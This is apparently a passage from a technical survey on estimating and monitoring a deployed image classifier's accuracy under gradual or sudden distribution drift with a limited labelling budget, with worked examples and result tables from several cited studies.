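| Labels used | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
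| Last week | 72% | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| Last two weeks | 73% | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Last three weeks | 74% | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Last five weeks | 76% | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| All ten weeks | 81% | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| All, discounted by γ = 0.5 | 74% | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| All, discounted by γ = 0.9 | 79% | 1.9 | 7.5 |

Three weeks is the best window here, and halving the weights each week works equally well. The best length depends on the speed of the drift. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, derive it for a quantity that changes by at most Δ per period. With one label per period, the best window is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and its error to Δ^(1/3). If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is about four times as long and the error is halved. If accuracy in the example fell by a quarter of a point a week, the best window would be about 11 weeks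 and the typical error about 2.3 points.

The user rarely knows Δ, so Han and colleagues choose the window from the data. For every window length, their rule computes the average and an allowance for sampling error. It then compares that average with those of all shorter windows, and counts any gap larger than the two allowances combined as bias. The rule picks the window with the smallest sum of bias and allowance. Its error is as small as that of the best window in hindsight, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

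That guarantee can be loose with few labels. In the example, the three-week and ten-week averages differ by seven points, but the two allowances add up to about 13 points with the settings Han and colleagues used in their experiments. On a typical sample, the rule would therefore detect no bias, average all ten weeks and report 81%.

Han and colleagues tested the rule on choosing between models, not on estimating one model's accuracy. The best fixed window was 64 weeks for the share of machine-learning preprints about deep learning, which drifted slowly, and four months for apartment prices in Dubai, which changed abruptly. The rule did nearly as well as the best fixed window on the prices but about 40% worse on the preprints.

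Averaging over a window also makes no use of any pattern in the drift. A straight line fitted to the ten weekly results would have a typical error of 3.5 points, lower than with any window, but only because the decline in the example is perfectly steady. Han and colleagues leave trends and seasonal patterns to future work. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses no explicit window and removes the noise from the series with wavelets.

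### Tracing new images back to old labels

If the images change gradually, the unlabelled ones can help carry old labels forward. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, start from one labelled set and link each new batch to the one before it. They use optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total squared distance between matched points is as small as possible. Here the points are the images' representations inside the network. Each new image gets a set of probabilities over the previous batch's images, and multiplying the tables of probabilities for successive batches links it to the original labelled images.

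Suppose a new picture is linked with equal weight to two earlier pictures. One traces back entirely to labelled cats, and the other traces back 60% to cats and 40% to dogs. The new picture then has a 0.8 probability of being a cat. If the classifier calls it a cat, it contributes 0.8 to the accuracy estimate. This is the same posterior accuracy estimate as before, except that the label posterior comes from neighbouring images instead of confusion matrices.

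The method also produces an uncertainty score, the average of √(q(1 − q)) over the batch, where q is the probability that the classifier's prediction is right. When the score passes 0.1, people label the half of the batch with the largest values of √(q(1 − q)). Those images keep their human labels, and later images that link to them inherit the labels.

Koebler and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits. They then rotated, enlarged or moved the digits a little further in each of 20 steps, with 200 new images per step. The rotation reached 180 degrees. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

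| Method | Rotation | Scaling | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 49.3 | 22.9 | 38.4 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 48.4 | 17.6 | 31.1 |
| Linking each batch directly to the labelled set | 21.9 | 6.8 | 31.1 |
| Linking step by step | 9.9 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| Linking step by step, with label requests | 7.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 |

Linking the batches in small steps did far better than linking each one directly to the starting data, because a digit still resembles itself after a 9-degree turn but may not after a 90-degree turn. The label requests helped with rotation and translation but not with scaling.

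Koebler and colleagues mark the label requests for the digits on a graph but don't give the number. They give counts for three artificial data sets of points in a plane, which they rotated or moved over 100 steps. Every version used the same trigger and differed only in which points people labelled. Labelling the most uncertain points took 10 to 15 requests, labelling random points took 22 to 35, and labelling the points with the highest expected cross-entropy loss took 19 to 35. The errors in the estimates were mostly similar, at 2 to 5 percentage points.

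Part of this saving is built in, because labelling the most uncertain images lowers the uncertainty score fastest, and that score triggers the next request. A fairer test gave all three versions the same number of requests at the same steps. On the hardest data set, the error was about 2.7 points when the most uncertain images were labelled and about 5 points when random ones were. Without any requests it was about 29 points, even though the shift was gradual.

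Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the average number of requests from 5.3 to 12.7 and cut the error from 3.6 to 2.2 points. Lowering it further to 0.02 increased the requests to 57 but did not reduce the error further.

The uncertainty score, however, is not a standard error and can be much larger. If 40 of 200 images are evenly split and the rest are certain, the score is 0.1, but with independent labels the standard error of the estimate is only 0.016. The score can also be too low, which is more dangerous. Optimal transport always links images, even after a sudden change, and if the linked images share the same wrong label, the score is zero and the method requests no new labels. Koebler and colleagues prove an error bound for gradual shifts that grows with every step, and concede that the method may not be the best choice for other kinds of shift.

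The gains were smaller on larger images. On ten ImageNet classes with seven gradual distortions, the average error was 5.4 points without label requests and 4.9 with them, compared with 6.6 for thresholded confidence. Koebler and colleagues also tested a real shift, using American yearbook portraits from 1936 to 2013 and a classifier trained on portraits from the early 1930s to tell male students from female ones. Its accuracy dropped sharply after 1966, probably in part because men's hairstyles came to look like women's from the 1930s. Of the label-free methods, only step-by-step linking followed the drop. In all these tests the requested labels came from the data set, so the effect of mistakes by human labellers remains untested.

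### One budget for judging a model and changing it

A hospital that finds its classifier failing will want to change it, and the same labels can help with that decision. Test-time adaptation changes a deployed model as new images arrive, for example by recomputing its normalisation statistics from the current batch, but it can lower accuracy. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined new statistics with averaging over mirror images on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. This raised accuracy from 50.9% to 59.7% when the images arrived in blocks by style, but cut it to 22.6% when they arrived sorted by class.

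Their controller, PORTAL, fixes the predictions of every candidate version of the model before asking for any label, so one label scores all of them. It groups images by the pattern of the candidates' predictions and keeps a running count of the true labels in each group. A candidate's estimated accuracy is

Σ over groups of (share of current images in the group) × (estimated probability there of the class that the candidate predicts).

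The method requests labels only while another candidate could still overtake the leading one. With the images sorted by class, it reached 51.3%, slightly above the unchanged model.

The running counts are a prior that can become outdated. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with four candidates, three classes and two groups, keeping the predictions and group sizes fixed while the true labels changed. The most common class in each group had a probability of 0.725 and the next 0.225. These two classes swapped places suddenly at batch 50 in one version and gradually over 20 batches in another. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen candidate after the change, with the number of labels collected in brackets. The stable column covers the same late batches as the sudden column, but in a simulation with no change.

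| Treatment of old labels | Stable | Sudden swap | Gradual swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all at full weight | 72.2% (0) | 22.5% (0) | 22.9% (0) |
| Discard after each batch | 62.6% (150) | 64.1% (150) | 63.4% (90) |
| Multiply by 0.9 each batch | 72.2% (150) | 67.7% (150) | 70.9% (85) |
| Keep all, plus one check per batch | 72.2% (50) | 27.2% (73) | 22.9% (30) |
| Same, and reset a group after a surprising label | 71.8% (132) | 55.4% (125) | 52.7% (71) |

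When every old label kept its full weight, the controller stayed with the wrong candidate. After fifty batches of consistent evidence, no number of new labels within the budget could change the choice, so the controller never requested another. Checks alone barely helped, partly because a tie-breaking rule sent the first check in every batch to the same group.

Discounting by 0.9 restored the right choice after seven batches on average, close to what a simple calculation gives. If people label the same number of images in each batch, the labels from before the swap make up 0.9^t of the total weight after t batches. The new majority class takes the lead when that share falls below half, after 6.6 batches.

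When the data change, an accuracy estimate recovers much more slowly than the choice of model. After seven batches the old labels still have 48% of the weight, so the correct candidate's estimated accuracy would be about 49%, although its true accuracy is 72.5%. The estimate would take about 31 batches to come within two points. Choosing a model only requires ranking the candidates correctly, so a discount on old labels that works well for choosing can be far too slow for estimating accuracy.

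Zhang and colleagues also tried requesting a short burst of labels after a surprising label. With at most 120 labels, choices after a sudden swap were 9.5 points more accurate with this method than with a discount of 0.95 per batch. The method recovered within ten batches in 92% of runs after a sudden change and in 80% after a gradual one. With 160 labels, the recovery rate after a gradual change rose to 94%.

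Forgetting old labels also requires more labels when nothing important has changed. On the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, keeping all the old labels gave 62.1% accuracy with 144 labels. Discounting them gave the same accuracy with 250, and an automatic change detector gave 61.9% with 263. That test used real images but did not deliberately change what the labels meant. The tests that did used simulated labels and no images, and all of them treated every label as correct.

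### When to stop, wait or spend everything

Träuble and colleagues suggest sharing one re-labelling budget across all time steps. A rule, perhaps from reinforcement learning, would decide whether to keep re-evaluating or save the budget for the next, better classifier. They did not build or test such a rule. When people do the labelling, next month's labels will probably be no more accurate than this month's, so the reason to save budget is instead that next month's labels will describe next month's images.

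In the example with 500 labels, using them all in the first week gives an estimate of 90% with a standard error of 1.3 points, which is 18 points too high by week ten. Holding some labels in reserve works better. Suppose people label 25 random images a week and keep the other 250 labels until the latest 100 random images include at least 17 errors. If accuracy stayed at 90%, this would happen in about 2% of four-week periods. With the two-point weekly decline, it would more likely than not happen by week six. Using the reserve on week seven's images would then give an estimate of about 78%, with a standard error of 2.6 points, but would leave no reserve for a later shift.

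A cumulative-sum chart is a more sensitive trigger than a fixed four-week count. It adds up how far the errors exceed the expected rate and never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + x − 0.10 − 0.04),

where x is 1 for an error and 0 for a right prediction. Here 0.10 is the original error rate and 0.04 is half the smallest rise worth catching, from 10% to 18%. In the example, the total tends to climb from week four, when the error rate passes 14%. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapt this chart to detect when an image classifier's probabilities stop being calibrated. Their version needs the true outcome of every prediction it monitors, so on a small budget it could run only on the labelled sample.

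Changes in the images themselves can also trigger labelling, since checking for them requires no labels. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that a rule using only past labels cannot avoid a delay while it waits for the next label. If people label one case in 100, such a rule misses a change just after a label for the next 99 cases. In tests on US census data, a trigger based on the inputs detected harmful shifts 3.4 to 19.5 times faster than the best of three rules based on past labels.

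A change in the inputs does not always make a classifier less accurate. Cao's income classifier, trained on Californians, had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The inputs shifted by similar amounts in South Dakota and Washington, DC, but the error rate rose to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in DC. The trigger still requested nearly every label in DC. When Cao changed the outcomes without changing the inputs, the trigger missed the change in all 500 runs of one task at the smallest budget. Adding a rule based on past labels reduced the misses to 49. A user who relies on the images to trigger labelling therefore needs a limit on how many labels one alarm can request, and a few randomly chosen images labelled every week whether or not there is an alarm.

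*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether performance has become unacceptably worse, but it does not track the current accuracy, which is a more ambitious goal. It limits false alarms without assuming anything specific about how the data drift.

Whether labelling can stop early depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose a hospital will keep its software if at least 80 of 100 random predictions are right. The labelling can stop at the 80th right prediction or the 21st wrong one, because the remaining labels cannot change the decision. PORTAL's stopping rule uses the same idea. It stopped after 140 labels, while a rule that waited for 95% confidence needed 393, and the chosen models were almost equally accurate (59.35% and 59.39%). But after the simulated swap, the same rule kept PORTAL from collecting labels because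 it relied on outdated counts.

If the hospital wants the accuracy figure itself, every label makes the estimate more precise, but the drift limits how much precision is useful. In week ten of the example, a standard error of one point would take about 2,000 labels, and a week later the accuracy would have moved by two points.

Systems that request labels to adapt a model have more reason to use them early than systems that request labels to measure it. On two streams of ImageNet-style pictures, *WISE-ATTA* (2026) used most of its labels early, when the shift was new and labels helped the model most, but kept some for the end.

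Labels can also arrive late. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) compared immediate labels with increasingly delayed ones on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The controller detected the drift equally fast, but with the longest delay it took about 15% longer to recover. In a running estimate, a label's weight should depend on the date of its image. If a radiologist confirms a diagnosis three weeks after the scan and the weights halve each week, the label should count at an eighth of full weight.
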